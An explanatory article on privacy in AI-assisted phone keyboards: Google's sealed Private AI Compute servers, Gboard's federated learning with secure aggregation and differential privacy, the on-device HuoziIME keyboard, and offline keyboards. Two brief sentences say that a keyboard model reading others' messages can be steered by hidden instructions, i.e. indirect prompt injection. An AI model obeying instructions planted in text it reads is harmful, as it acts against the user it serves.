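For Personalized suggestions, Google uses Private AI Compute, a sealed cloud processing system whose servers are built so that their operator can't read the data. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) presents it as a way to use Google's larger Gemini models while ensuring that no one else can see the user's personal data, "not even Google". Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) lists screen content and end-to-end encrypted messages among the data that such AI features may need.

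Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain how it handles a request. If Lena asked for a draft and her phone used the cloud, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Lena's phone proves to a Google server that it is a genuine device. The server signs a digital token without seeing the token's final form, so Google can't later use it to link the request to her phone.
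2. The phone connects through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. The relay sees the phone's network address but can't read the request. Google's servers process the request without learning the address.
3. The phone checks the server using a public key that comes with its software. Google's key store will use the matching private key only for a server that has a pass from Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the pass after the server's hardware has produced a signed statement of the software it is running. Engineers call this remote attestation.
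4. The phone encrypts Lena's draft and the screen context so that only an approved server can open them.
5. The server decrypts the request inside an enclave, an isolated area of a processor with encrypted memory that the machine's administrators can't read. It then sends the request, encrypted again, through another enclave to Google's own AI chips, where Gemini writes a draft.
6. Another enclave checks the draft against Google's policies and for copyrighted material before it goes back to the phone. The servers keep Lena's data only in working memory and discard it when the session ends.

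The phone doesn't check the server's software itself. It trusts the key because Google's key store and Borg Prime should reject a server running any other software. This makes it hard for one employee to install a program that copies messages, but Google controls both systems.

### What outsiders can check

A Pixel owner can check the phone's network log to see when the phone used Private AI Compute. Google also publishes a digest of each program that the servers run, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. An auditor can use the digest to confirm that a copy of the program is the right one, but not to learn what the program does.

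NCC Group examined the system in much more depth. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on the project, according to the firm's *Public Report* (Anderson et al., 2025). The report lists 11 findings: three of medium risk, four of low risk and four for information only. Two of the medium-risk flaws could let an attacker overload parts of the system. The third could sometimes let someone work out who had sent a request by comparing the times of different connections. Google replied that such matching is difficult because so many people use the system at once.

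The consultants also noticed that the system didn't pad messages to a standard size. As with TLS, an observer could therefore estimate a request's length, but would learn little from that alone.

Some of their conclusions relied on what Google told or showed them. They didn't have permission to test crashes themselves, so Google staff crashed three programs over a screen share and showed that the crashes saved no copy of the programs' memory. They couldn't confirm Google's statement that only those three programs handled users' raw data.

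The review left out phone apps and ended before Personalized suggestions came out. It supports Google's claims about the servers, but it doesn't show what Gboard captures from the screen, whether the snapshot includes more than the current conversation, or what the keyboard keeps on the phone.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of data being exposed unless Google, "as a whole organization", decides to expose it. They considered this remaining risk unavoidable because an AI chip has to work on readable data, so the company that designs the chip could always build in a way to copy that data. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a modern language model.

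Google's promise that nobody can see the data is therefore too absolute. The system protects Lena much better than an ordinary server whose owner promises not to look. It would have greatly reduced the harm from a mistake like ai.type's open database, since there should be no stored messages to find. But a government could try to force Google to change the system, and if it also forced Cloudflare or Fastly to cooperate, it might be able to link a request to a person.

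Google said such changes should become easier to detect, because it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. At the time of the review, auditors still needed Google's permission and access to its internal systems.

### Apple's more open version

In 2024, Apple introduced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, which also discards data after each request and prevents administrators from looking inside a running server. In 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some Apple Intelligence features would run on Google Cloud machines with Nvidia chips, under the same privacy requirements. Google Cloud says the companies developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

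Apple lets outsiders check more than Google did in 2025. It publishes the programs themselves and promises researchers tools and access to live servers in a research mode. On Google Cloud, certain critical parts must also prove which software they are running through hardware from at least two independent companies, so one compromised supplier shouldn't be able to defeat the check alone.

Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, so its users depend on the company too. But researchers don't need a contract with Apple to look for a program that copies data. Apple was still adding some of the protections when it announced the Google Cloud version.

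### The other person in the chat

Sealed servers limit who can see the messages sent to a Gboard user, but they don't give the senders a choice. The user can turn off Personalized suggestions, but a sender may not know that the user's keyboard has them. In a group chat of ten people, one person who uses the feature could expose the other nine people's messages to it.

Gboard's snapshot can include Ana's message even if it was sent with end-to-end encryption, because Lena's phone has to display it in readable form. Hiding Lena's network address doesn't make the text anonymous, because messages often contain names, addresses and appointments.

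Google's published answer is mainly about the phone's owner. In *Android’s Agentic Future*, Google promises "explicit user control", data protection and transparency, and says that "you decide whether your data is shared". Google treats the choice as Lena's even when the words on her screen are Ana's. The technical protections also cover Ana, since Private AI Compute should use her messages only to answer the request and then discard them.

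There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to Lena. People have always shown messages to friends and asked how to reply, and Ana can't prevent that. A draft from a sealed server may be less intrusive than a friend reading the whole conversation.

But when Lena asks a friend, she usually chooses what to show and knows she is sharing it. When she taps a button to improve her own sentence, she may not realise that the snapshot also includes Ana's. If the model reads other people's messages, those people can also influence it, including through indirect prompt injection.

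Gboard could reduce the problem by asking Lena which messages it may use. Messaging apps could also let Ana mark a conversation as unavailable to writing tools, though Gboard and other keyboards would have to respect the mark. Either change would make the feature slower or less helpful, but would give Ana some protection that doesn't depend on Lena finding a menu.

### The Chinese dispute over sending screens to the cloud

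Chinese companies and researchers faced a more extreme version of this question after ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone with a built-in Doubao AI agent in December 2025. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes how the agent could read the screen and tap buttons in other apps as if it were the user. Within days, many of China's biggest apps had blocked it, including WeChat, Taobao and Alipay.

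Some users found their bank balances visible in Doubao on their other devices. People also asked what would happen to information about bystanders in shared chats and files. The companies that own the apps had commercial reasons to object as well, since an agent that uses an app for someone can take traffic away from them.

An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that the phone uploaded an image of the screen for each step of a task that required planning. The expert said ByteDance's servers did not store the images or use them for training. The agent could remember a user's preferences, but this setting was off by default and kept the data on the phone.

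Gboard's feature offers text that the user can reject, which makes it much narrower than the Doubao agent, which could operate a shopping or payment app. Google has published a technical account and paid for an outside review of its servers. These are better evidence than the expert's description of ByteDance's practice.

Even so, one of the proposals that followed would affect both designs by requiring phones to process particularly sensitive material, such as chat logs and photo albums, without sending it to the cloud. Under this Chinese proposal, people wouldn't need to trust the company that runs the server, and Ana's messages would stay on Lena's phone. Google could argue that a sealed server offers the same privacy as the phone, and for most users the practical difference may be small.

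A rule requiring drafts to be written on the phone might make them worse, because a phone can't run the largest models. But Gboard's earlier writing tools did all their rewriting on the phone, and many people who want help with a sentence may not need a larger model that also reads the conversation.

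## How Gboard learns from typing without uploading the text

Google improves Gboard's next-word suggestions with federated learning, in which phones train a small model on what people type and send Google the changes to the model instead of the text. In 2022, researchers showed that the changes from one phone can reveal the words its owner typed. Google can hide each phone's changes from its server, but as of early 2024 it did this for only two of its language models. It also now limits how much each Gboard language model trained on users' typing can retain from any one phone. A system introduced in 2026 does upload the training text, in encrypted form.

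### One round of training

Large language models have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Gboard models that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe have between 2.4 and 6.4 million. Google trains separate models for different languages and countries. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, explain how training works:

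1. Google's server selects hundreds or thousands of available phones and sends them the current model. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, a phone takes part only while it is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use.
2. Each phone has the model predict words that its owner has already typed, and adjusts the parameters to make those words more likely.
3. The phone sends the server the resulting changes, called an update.
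4. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model.
5. The next round starts from the new version. After enough rounds (2,800 for one US English model), engineers test the model and release it to phones, where it replaces the old one.

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which introduced this way of averaging, gives more weight to phones with more data:

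w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here w is the new model, wₖ is the model after training on phone k, nₖ is the number of training examples on that phone, and n is the total for all phones in the round. If a parameter ends up at 0.5 on a phone with 300 examples and at 0.1 on a phone with 100, its new value is 0.4. The Gboard models with privacy guarantees instead give every phone equal weight, regardless of how much its user types.

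A team separate from Gboard runs the server. Zhang and colleagues write that the server combines updates immediately and doesn't log individual updates or give anyone access to them. Gboard's engineers can see only the combined model after each round. But these are internal rules, and a phone's owner can't check that Google follows them.

### What one phone's update reveals

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, tested how much someone could learn from a single update. They extracted the next-word model from the Gboard app, trained it on American text messages, and tried to recover the messages from the resulting changes to the model.

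The model gives each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary a score for how likely it is to come next. Training pushes the scores of typed words in one direction and all other scores in the opposite direction. Anyone with the model from before and after training can identify the typed words by subtracting one version from the other. When the researchers trained the model on "learning online is not so private", this method identified exactly those six words.

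This doesn't give the order of the words. To find it, the researchers had the trained model build sentences from the recovered words, then kept the sentences that training had made much more predictable.

Word recovery worked about equally well on sets of 16 to 256 messages. Sentence recovery improved when the simulated phone made many passes over the same messages (the researchers tried up to 1,000), but it sometimes worked after a single pass.

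The attack requires one phone's update, separate from everyone else's, and the model the phone started from. Google's server would have both unless something hid the individual updates. The researchers produced all the updates themselves from four-word messages, so they did not recover any real user's typing or show that Google had done so.

The attack also could not recover words missing from the dictionary, because the model replaces them all with the same placeholder. If Lena's phone trained the model on her message about the biopsy, the attack could not recover the name of a small clinic, but it could probably recover "please don't tell".

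Suliman and Leith then tried adding random noise on the phone. Noise added during training hardly helped, because they could ignore the smallest changes and still find the typed words. Adding enough noise to the finished update stopped them from recovering sentences, but it also ruined the model.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets the server calculate the sum of many updates without seeing any single one. In a simplified example, three phones have updates of 4, 7 and −2. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If the secret numbers are 50, 20 and 30, the phones might send 74, −13 and −52. None of these reveals the original update, but they add up to 9, the correct total.

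With secure aggregation, the server no longer has the individual update that Suliman and Leith's attack needs. They wrote in 2022 that Gboard did not use secure aggregation. In June 2023 Google released a US English next-word model trained with it, and Google has also used it for Spanish in Spain.

The protection works only if the server and enough of the phones follow the protocol. Suliman and Leith object that Google runs both the server and the system that confirms which phones are genuine. A dishonest operator could fill the rest of Lena's round with fake phones, subtract their known updates from the total and be left with her update.

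They conclude that secure aggregation therefore adds no security against Google, which is right if Google is prepared to cheat. But it still makes snooping harder for a curious employee, who could simply read the updates on an ordinary server. Getting around secure aggregation requires creating thousands of fake phones, which takes a deliberate plan and probably several people's help.

Secure aggregation was also slow, and phones had to stay online while they exchanged several rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova say in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) that this limited its use. Their newer protocol needs only one message from each phone that contributes data. Google is introducing it to collect statistics from an Android safety service.

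### What differential privacy promises

Even if the server never sees Lena's update, the finished model could contain something she typed. Google sends the model to millions of phones, and Suliman and Leith showed that outsiders can extract it from the app.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation releases. For training, the limit is:

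Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training process. D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in whether they include the data from Lena's phone. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would suggest "biopsy" after "my". The limit must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

Epsilon (ε) controls how far the two probabilities can differ, so a smaller value means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for very rare cases where that limit fails. Google sets it to 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

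If we ignore delta, an epsilon of 1 means Lena's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.7. An epsilon of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000. Say training without her phone had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that suggests one of her private phrases. Including her phone could raise that chance to at most about three in a million with an epsilon of 1, or about 2.2% with an epsilon of 10.

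*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes an epsilon of 1 as strong and 10 as reasonable. The factor of 22,000 allowed by an epsilon of 10 doesn't sound reasonable, but the formula covers the worst possible case. The paper cites research in which people try to attack trained models, which suggests that real models may leak less than the formula allows. If so, users of a model with an epsilon of 10 are relying mostly on those tests, because the guarantee rules out very little.

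### Clipping and noise in an invented example

Suppose an update were a single number showing how strongly "biopsy" should follow "my". Three phones send 1, 2 and −1. Lena has typed "my biopsy" all week, so her phone calculates 40. If the maximum is 5, her phone clips the number to 5 before sending it, which reduces the total of the four updates from 42 to 7.

The server then adds random noise, typically about 35 in either direction, so the total might be −20 or 50. Nobody could tell from that total whether Lena took part, but it would also be useless for improving the keyboard. If 6,500 phones sent 1 on average, the total would be about 6,500. The same noise would hardly change that total, but it would still typically be much larger than Lena's contribution, which could be no more than 5.

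The example borrows some real settings. For British English, Xu and colleagues used a clipping limit of 5, noise seven times as large and at least 6,500 phones per round. But a real update contains millions of numbers, and each gets its own noise, while the limit applies to the size of the whole update. Noise is therefore a much bigger problem than in the example, and the model needs many rounds to learn useful patterns.

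In Gboard, the phone clips each update, and the server adds noise after combining the updates. This form of differential privacy protects Lena from people who examine the finished model. It doesn't stop Suliman and Leith's attack, which uses her update before the server adds noise. Secure aggregation addresses that attack, so a model needs both protections.

### The guarantees Google has published

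Google released its first Gboard model with a formal privacy guarantee in February 2022. By February 2024 it had more than 30, in at least seven languages and 15 countries. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data now have such guarantees.

The strength of the privacy guarantee varies greatly. The last column of the table gives the largest factor by which one phone could change the probability of a result, ignoring delta, which is 10⁻¹⁰ throughout.

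| Next-word model | Epsilon | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish in Spain, 2022 | 8.9 | About 7,300 |
| Portuguese in Portugal, 2023 | 13.69 | About 880,000 |
| US English with secure aggregation, 2023 | 4.49 | About 89 |
| Spanish in Spain, by February 2024 | 3.42 | About 31 |
| Portuguese in Brazil, by February 2024 | 0.994 | About 2.7 |

Much of the difference between the two Portuguese models comes from the number of phones available. Google estimated it could draw on 16.6 million phones in Brazil but only 830,000 in Portugal. In Brazil it used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. With fewer phones, Google has to use the same ones more often, which weakens the privacy guarantee. People who type in a language or region with few Gboard users may get much less protection from the same technique.

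The privacy guarantee covers everything a phone contributes to a training run. This is better than protecting each sentence separately, since Lena might mention her biopsy in twenty messages. The guarantee is weaker for someone who types on both a phone and a tablet, because both devices can contribute.

It also covers only one training run. A phone set to German, for instance, could help train both the model that suggests the next word and the one that ranks candidates, and the possible privacy losses from the two add up. Xu and colleagues' calculation leaves out the tuning of the training settings and the live tests used to choose the final model.

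### What the noise cost in accuracy

In live tests, Xu and colleagues compared the new models with the old ones. In the United States, Brazil and India, the old models were neural networks without differential privacy. The rate at which people picked a suggested word changed by between −0.39% and +0.19%, and the share of predictions that matched what people typed rose by 0.11% to 0.40%. In five European countries, where the old models were n-gram models, people picked suggestions 3% to 8% more often.

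These results show that Google could add the privacy guarantees without making suggestions noticeably worse. They don't show how much the noise alone affected the models, because the team also trained the new models on public web pages first, which helped offset it. The larger drawback was the amount of computing required, since each round needed thousands of phones and training took hundreds or thousands of rounds.

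### Synthetic typing for larger models

Gboard's proofreading tool uses a language model with billions of parameters. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states that private training on phones works reliably only up to about 10 million parameters. For the proofreader, Google's researchers used synthetic typing data, which is text that a model writes to resemble what people type.

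Google uses a large model to turn web articles into phone conversations or invent chats between family members. In Gboard tests, a small next-word model first trained on these synthetic conversations was 22.8% more accurate, in relative terms, than one first trained on ordinary web text. Further training on real typing still improved the first model significantly, and Xu and Zhang call that step critical before release.

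To teach proofreading, the researchers had Google's Gemini model play an English teacher and add mistakes that pupils might make, such as changing "has nice furniture" to "have nice furnitures". Gemini then corrected each sentence, and the researchers discarded the roughly 40% of examples in which the correction didn't match the original. After adding typing slips, such as missing or swapped letters, they had about 1.2 million pairs of faulty and correct sentences.

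Real typing influenced the proofreader indirectly. The team trained a model of about 8 million parameters on web text, then trained a copy further on users' phones, with an epsilon below 10. If the copy rated a sentence much more likely than the original did, the sentence probably resembled real phone typing. The team combined these ratings with results from earlier live tests to decide which examples should count most.

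The finished proofreader improved on key measures by 2.47% to 7.18% in live tests. These gains came from the whole method, including the much larger set of examples, so they don't show how much the private ratings contributed.

This approach keeps users' sentences out of the large model's training data. Anything calculated from the small model's ratings is covered by that model's privacy guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover the live tests, which measured how often people clicked on and accepted corrections. Synthetic text can contain personal details that the large model learned from the web, so Google runs a filter to remove them.

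### The system that uploads encrypted text

InfoQ (2025) reports that in 2025 Google began using sealed servers to find new words for Gboard in more than 900 languages. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extends this approach to training. Instead of training the model themselves, phones encrypt the raw training data and upload it to the servers, which train the model.

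Google's help page said in June 2026 that federated learning "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google", which describes the older method. Under the new one, the text leaves the phone, and users depend on encryption and sealed hardware to keep Google from reading it.

Before uploading anything, the phone checks that a public log contains Google's rules for using the data. The rules include the full training program, and the key system should release a decryption key only to a server running that program. The rules can also set a maximum privacy loss, and the program stops if the calculated loss exceeds it. The keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days, though the system enforces this only on a "best-effort basis".

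Outsiders can read the program and check how it adds noise, even without a participating phone. They could not check what Google's server did in the older system. The training system is also more open than Private AI Compute was when NCC Group reviewed it, because at that time Google published only digests of Private AI Compute's programs.

Uploading is less work for a phone than training, so more phones can contribute. For a Japanese model, the old system ran for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

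The server has all the data before training starts, so it can spread out each phone's contributions evenly, which reduces the noise needed for the same privacy guarantee. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast with a new English model as with the existing one and changed about as many words. The new model's privacy loss was 0.215 zCDP, compared with 0.641 for the existing model. Daly and colleagues report this as a threefold improvement, but it is less than twofold in epsilon, which a standard conversion shows is at most about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

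The main new risk is a failure of the sealed hardware. Gascón and Raykova note that researchers regularly find ways to extract information from such hardware and expect to find more. An attacker who broke into the old system had to reconstruct typing from updates, whereas a successful attack on the new one could expose the text itself. But most of the old models did not use secure aggregation, so their updates reached Google's server in a form that could reveal typed words. The new system probably protects better against a curious employee, and outsiders can check much more of it. People who want their text to stay on the phone whatever happens to Google's servers would need to opt out.

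### What the guarantees leave out, and how to opt out

Differential privacy limits what a model can retain from training, but it does not apply to text that Gboard sends to a model for a suggestion. If Lena asks for a reply and Gboard uses the cloud, the server has to process her actual words, and only the sealed processing protects them. The guarantees don't cover Gboard's telemetry either.

Google turns federated learning on by default. Users can turn it off on an Android phone by switching off "Improve for everyone" under Settings > System > Language & input > On-screen keyboard > Gboard > Privacy. The separate "Personalize for you" setting improves recognition for one person and saves its data on the phone. "Delete learned words and data" clears what Gboard has saved there.

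One argument for enrolling users by default is that more participants allow a stronger privacy guarantee for each of them. If most people in Portugal opted out, those who remained would get either a weaker guarantee or a worse model. But Google could explain this and ask people when they first set up the keyboard, instead of leaving the choice six menus deep.

Google asks before it collects voice recordings for training. If people agree, they send snippets of up to 25 seconds, which Google may keep for 18 months and human reviewers may hear. Federated learning has a separate setting, so people who decline to donate audio may still contribute through it unless they turn it off.

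## HuoziIME, a keyboard whose language model stays on the phone

HuoziIME is an experimental Chinese keyboard for Android. Its language model runs on the phone, so it can suggest text without sending what the user types to a server. On a test phone, it was fast enough to suggest short phrases. But it stores a memory of what the user types, partly in plain text. In tests, its model also failed to reject unsuitable material more than a quarter of the time. FUTO Keyboard and HeliBoard, which people can install now, have no network access and store much less, but they can't draft or rewrite messages.

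### How HuoziIME suggests text

Baocai Shan, Yuzhuang Xu and Wanxiang Che of the Harbin Institute of Technology describe the keyboard in *HUOZIIME*. They started with Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model with about 600 million parameters, and trained it further on internet conversations and on dialogues written by a language model, so that it could write in three preset styles.

As the user types, HuoziIME shows its top suggestion inline at the cursor and lists alternatives in a panel. The user taps a suggestion to accept it. HuoziIME's model works throughout ordinary typing, whereas most commercial keyboards use a language model only for larger tasks, such as rewriting a draft.

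A useful reply also depends on the conversation. Android isolates apps from each other, so a chat app has to pass its messages to HuoziIME. The researchers built a companion app that does this. In other apps, the model works only from what the user types. This access is more limited than Gboard's snapshot of the screen, and the model receives Ana's messages only if Lena's chat app shares them.

### Speed and memory use on one phone

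The researchers compressed the model from 1.34 GB to 485 MB, mainly by storing its parameters at lower precision, about four bits each. They don't report how much this changed the quality of its suggestions.

The test phone had 12 GB of memory and a Dimensity 9000, a high-end chip that MediaTek announced in 2021. The model generated 24 to 25 tokens a second, each a short piece of text, often one or two Chinese characters. At that speed, a five-token phrase would take about a fifth of a second and a 100-token message about four seconds.

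The first candidate took 0.8 to 1.7 seconds to appear from a cold start, depending on how much text the model had to process. Such a delay after every key press would make the keyboard unusable. HuoziIME avoids most of it by saving its earlier calculations, so the model processes only the new text when the user adds a character. Shan, Xu and Che call the remaining delay "near-zero" but don't give a figure.

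The model needed about 1.12 GB of extra memory at its peak, or 9% of the test phone's memory. On a phone with 4 GB, it would need 28%, and the phone might have to close other apps. Apple's limit on keyboard memory would probably rule out the same design for a third-party iPhone keyboard. The researchers give no battery results, which matter for a model that runs whenever someone types.

These speeds are good enough for finishing a phrase on a fairly powerful phone, but they don't show that the phone could replace a server for harder jobs, such as drafting a reply to a long conversation. The longest context in the speed tests was 512 tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's small size limits its reasoning.

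### What the keyboard remembers

HuoziIME stores its typing memory in three layers:

- A cache of up to 24 MB saves calculations for the writing styles and for individual memories, so the model can reuse them quickly.
- A list holds facts about the user in plain text, with an index for finding facts by meaning.
- A set of logs records the user's interactions and the model's decisions. The system turns these into data for further training.

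When a conversation ends or the user switches apps, the model looks for facts worth keeping. After Lena's message to Ana, it might store "The user has a biopsy on Tuesday". If that fact seems relevant later, the model can retrieve it and use it in a suggestion.

The researchers tested each step separately:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a memory when one is needed | 342 of 343 | 99.7% |
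| Turning a fact into a valid record | 163 of 169 | 96.4% |
| Declining to store an unsuitable fragment | 87 of 122 | 71.3% |
| Finding the right memory among the top four results | 179 of 200 | 89.5% |
| Using that memory correctly in a suggestion | 156 of 179 | 87.2% |

The last two rows together mean that the model found the right fact and used it correctly in 156 of 200 cases, or 78%.

### What the 35 failures mean

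It is unclear what the 122 unsuitable fragments contained. *HUOZIIME* says the model is meant to reject "noisy or sensitive fragments", but when describing the test it mentions only "meaningless context" that would clutter the memory. It doesn't give separate results for sensitive text.

The 35 failures would mostly waste space if all the fragments were small talk, but if some were passwords or medical details, the keyboard could keep a lasting record of things it was supposed to discard. Lena therefore can't tell from the 71.3% how often the model would store something private.

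The model may not have stored anything in some of the failed cases. To pass, it had to reply with only a marker meaning there was nothing to remember. The researchers' training rules treat extra text around the marker as a separate, milder mistake, and the test results don't show how many failures were of this kind.

A perfect score wouldn't settle the privacy question either. Lena's biopsy is sensitive, but it is also a clear fact that could help her finish a later message, so a model that is good at recognising useful facts may be more likely to store it.

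The training rules also lean slightly towards storing. The model scores −1.5 for refusing a real fact but only −1.0 for storing something it should have refused. A correct refusal scores 1.5, and a correct record scores 1.5 plus 0.2 for each field it fills in. For a record with three fields, a model trying to maximise its average score would store a fragment if the probability p that it was a real fact satisfied:

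2.1p − 1.0(1 − p) > −1.5p + 1.5(1 − p)

This gives p > 0.41, so the model would store some fragments that were, by its own estimate, more likely to be unsuitable than useful. The training method also rescales the scores for each prompt, which may reduce this effect. But a cautious keyboard should use a threshold above 0.5, because users can't undo a leak, and forgetting a fact only means they have to retype it.

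The test cases came from synthetic data that the team had already generated, so they may be easier than real typing. Slothing's *sloth ime models*, which covers another on-device Chinese input method, reports that an earlier prediction model scored 47.3 on test text nearly identical to its training text, but only 4.6 on fresh text. HuoziIME's results may not be inflated in this way, but only a test on new, realistic messages could rule that out.

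The only user feedback came from four volunteers on the team, all with a background in language processing. They said the memory and writing styles made typing easier. This feedback is encouraging for a prototype, but it doesn't show whether the keyboard stored things they would have wanted deleted.

### What a thief or malware could find

Someone who got into HuoziIME's files could read the list of facts without decoding anything. The logs could also reveal the exchanges that the facts came from. But plain text also lets the owner check what the keyboard has stored and delete mistakes.

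Android provides some protection. After a restart, much of a modern phone's storage stays encrypted until the owner unlocks it, as FUTO explains in its keyboard manual. Android also normally stops one app from reading another's private files. The memory is more exposed to a thief who knows the PIN, a partner who borrows the unlocked phone, or malware that controls the whole system.

These people could often read Lena's messages anyway, but the memory would give them a short list of facts instead of years of conversation to search. It could also outlast the messages. If Lena's chat with Ana deletes messages after a day, the keyboard may still have a note about the biopsy. HuoziIME lets users delete stored data, but its developers don't describe an expiry date for memories.

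A private fact could also appear in a suggestion. If Lena starts a message to her mother with "On Tuesday I'm", the keyboard might offer "having a biopsy". Even if Lena doesn't accept it, someone sitting beside her could read it. The researchers don't describe any rule that keeps facts from one conversation out of another, and they report that the model sometimes searches its memory unnecessarily.

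The logs might not stay on the phone either. Shan, Xu and Che write that the training data made from them could support "on-device or online fine-tuning". Online training would presumably require uploading that data, which conflicts with their principle of keeping context and memory on the phone. Training on the phone would avoid the upload, but the model could then retain a fact even after it was deleted from the list.

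### The researchers' comparison of six commercial keyboards

*HUOZIIME* compares the keyboard with six commercial ones. "Cloud-first" means that the AI features mainly run on servers.

| Keyboard | Language model | Where it runs | Main AI features | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftKey | GPT-4 Turbo | Cloud-first | Writing help, emoji | None |
| Baidu | ERNIE Bot | Cloud-first | Writing help, rewriting, emotional chat | Short-term |
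| Sogou | Hunyuan | Cloud-first | Tidying speech, translation | None that lasts |
| iFlytek | Spark | Phone and cloud | Preset personas, completion | None that lasts |
| WeChat | Hunyuan | Cloud-first | Looking up information, correcting errors | Short-term |
| Doubao | Doubao | Cloud-first | Speech, prediction | None that lasts |

This is the researchers' own reading of competing products, and they don't describe any tests behind it. It may also be out of date. For example, they write that the Doubao keyboard doesn't learn habits, but ifanr reported that by September 2026 it was syncing a personal word list between devices.

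Third-party phone keyboards had 854 million active users in China in July 2026, according to the research firm Analysys. Tencent released a voice tool called Chatterfly on November 30, 2026. In an article on the launch, the Chinese technology writer 怪哥 argues that companies may want keyboards partly for the context they provide, since a person's chats, shopping searches and work are otherwise spread across many apps.

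A small iPhone keyboard called GuruIM makes this kind of record its main selling point. It saves typing, clipboard contents and context so that the user can export them to any language model. The user controls the export, but once the history reaches an online model, its privacy depends on that model's provider.

### Offline keyboards people can install

FUTO (2026) says in its privacy policy that its Android keyboard doesn't request network permission and so can't connect to the internet on its own. The version distributed outside Google's store used to have that permission. FUTO's *0.1.20 update* explains that the company removed it to offer more than a promise not to send people's typing, and that users lost automatic update checks as a result.

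This is stronger than a privacy policy because Android enforces it. Some information can still leave the phone. If the app crashes, users can choose to email a report, which may include typing data, and they can check the file first. In the Google Play version, Google's own services can also send crash reports automatically.

FUTO includes an optional language model for predictions and autocorrect, but it works only in English and may be too slow on cheap phones. The keyboard also learns new words, except in fields that an app has marked as excluded from learning. It might learn the name of Lena's clinic, but it wouldn't store the fact that she has an appointment there on Tuesday.

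Even with this simpler memory, users who want to delete every learned word have to turn off personalised suggestions and then open the keyboard once. FUTO also lets them export their settings, personal dictionary, clipboard and learned words in one file. This is handy for moving to a new phone, but anyone who gets the file may learn a lot about its owner.

HeliBoard also has no internet permission and relies on dictionaries stored on the phone. Bhutani (2026), in *The best Android keyboard app isn't on the Play Store*, recommends it but found its predictions noticeably less accurate than Gboard's during fast typing. Swipe typing requires a separate download, and users have to move their data to a new phone themselves.

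Local prediction doesn't always need a large language model. Hämäläinen, Rueter and Alnajjar (2026), in *Open-Source FUTO Keyboard Layouts and Predictive Text for a Few Endangered Languages*, built word lists for five languages related to Finnish. For Livonian they had only about 3,000 words of text, far too little to show which words are common, so they estimated that from Finnish word frequencies and used the Livonian text to estimate which grammatical forms people use most. The lists can complete words but can't predict the next one, and the researchers haven't measured how well the lists work for typists.

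LeanType, a free Android keyboard, comes closer to offering the writing tools that FUTO and HeliBoard lack. According to LeanBitLab's *LeanType v4.1.6*, one edition has no internet permission and can proofread with a local language model that users add as a plugin. The edition the developers recommend for convenience uses cloud AI, so people who want privacy have to choose their edition carefully.

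### What local processing removes and leaves

If a keyboard runs its model on the phone and sends nothing out, eavesdroppers have nothing to intercept, and the keyboard's maker has no drafts to leak or use for training. This design would have protected users from the flaws in Chinese cloud keyboards and from the leak of typed text from ai.type.

Local models can still steer what people write. HuoziIME's preset styles are designed to change a message's tone, and its developers acknowledge that some bias may remain in the training data. A local model can also follow instructions hidden in a message it reads.

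An update may also connect an offline keyboard to the internet. An older description of Unexpected Keyboard, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Unexpected Keyboard*, included the promise that the app "doesn't make any network requests". APKMirror's *What's new in Unexpected Keyboard 2.0.2* (2026) shows that this promise was gone from the description by May 2026. A user then reported in *Unexpected Keyboard*, a thread on the F-Droid app store's forum, that version 2.0.4 had added full network access.

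The user noticed the change only because a firewall app flagged it. The thread contains no evidence that the keyboard sent anyone's typing anywhere, and it may have needed the connection for something harmless, such as downloading dictionaries. But people who had chosen the keyboard because it was offline could easily have missed the change.

Typewise, which advertised its keyboard as private, was more open about a similar change. In *Typewise Keyboard 3.0*, co-founder Eberle said the company was adding an internet connection for new features but wouldn't collect data from the keyboard. The connection, according to Eberle, belonged to the app and not to the keyboard inside it. But Android grants network access to the whole app, so users had to trust Typewise not to let the keyboard use it. The company also offered a separate offline edition without the network permission, so users could choose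 a keyboard that Android itself kept off the internet.

A new owner can also change what an app does. gHacks' *Warning* reports on the sale of Simple Mobile Tools, a suite of free Android apps, to a company known for adding advertising and tracking to the apps it buys. Because the code was open, a contributor could copy the apps and promise to maintain them under another name, but existing users still had to hear about the sale and switch to the copies.

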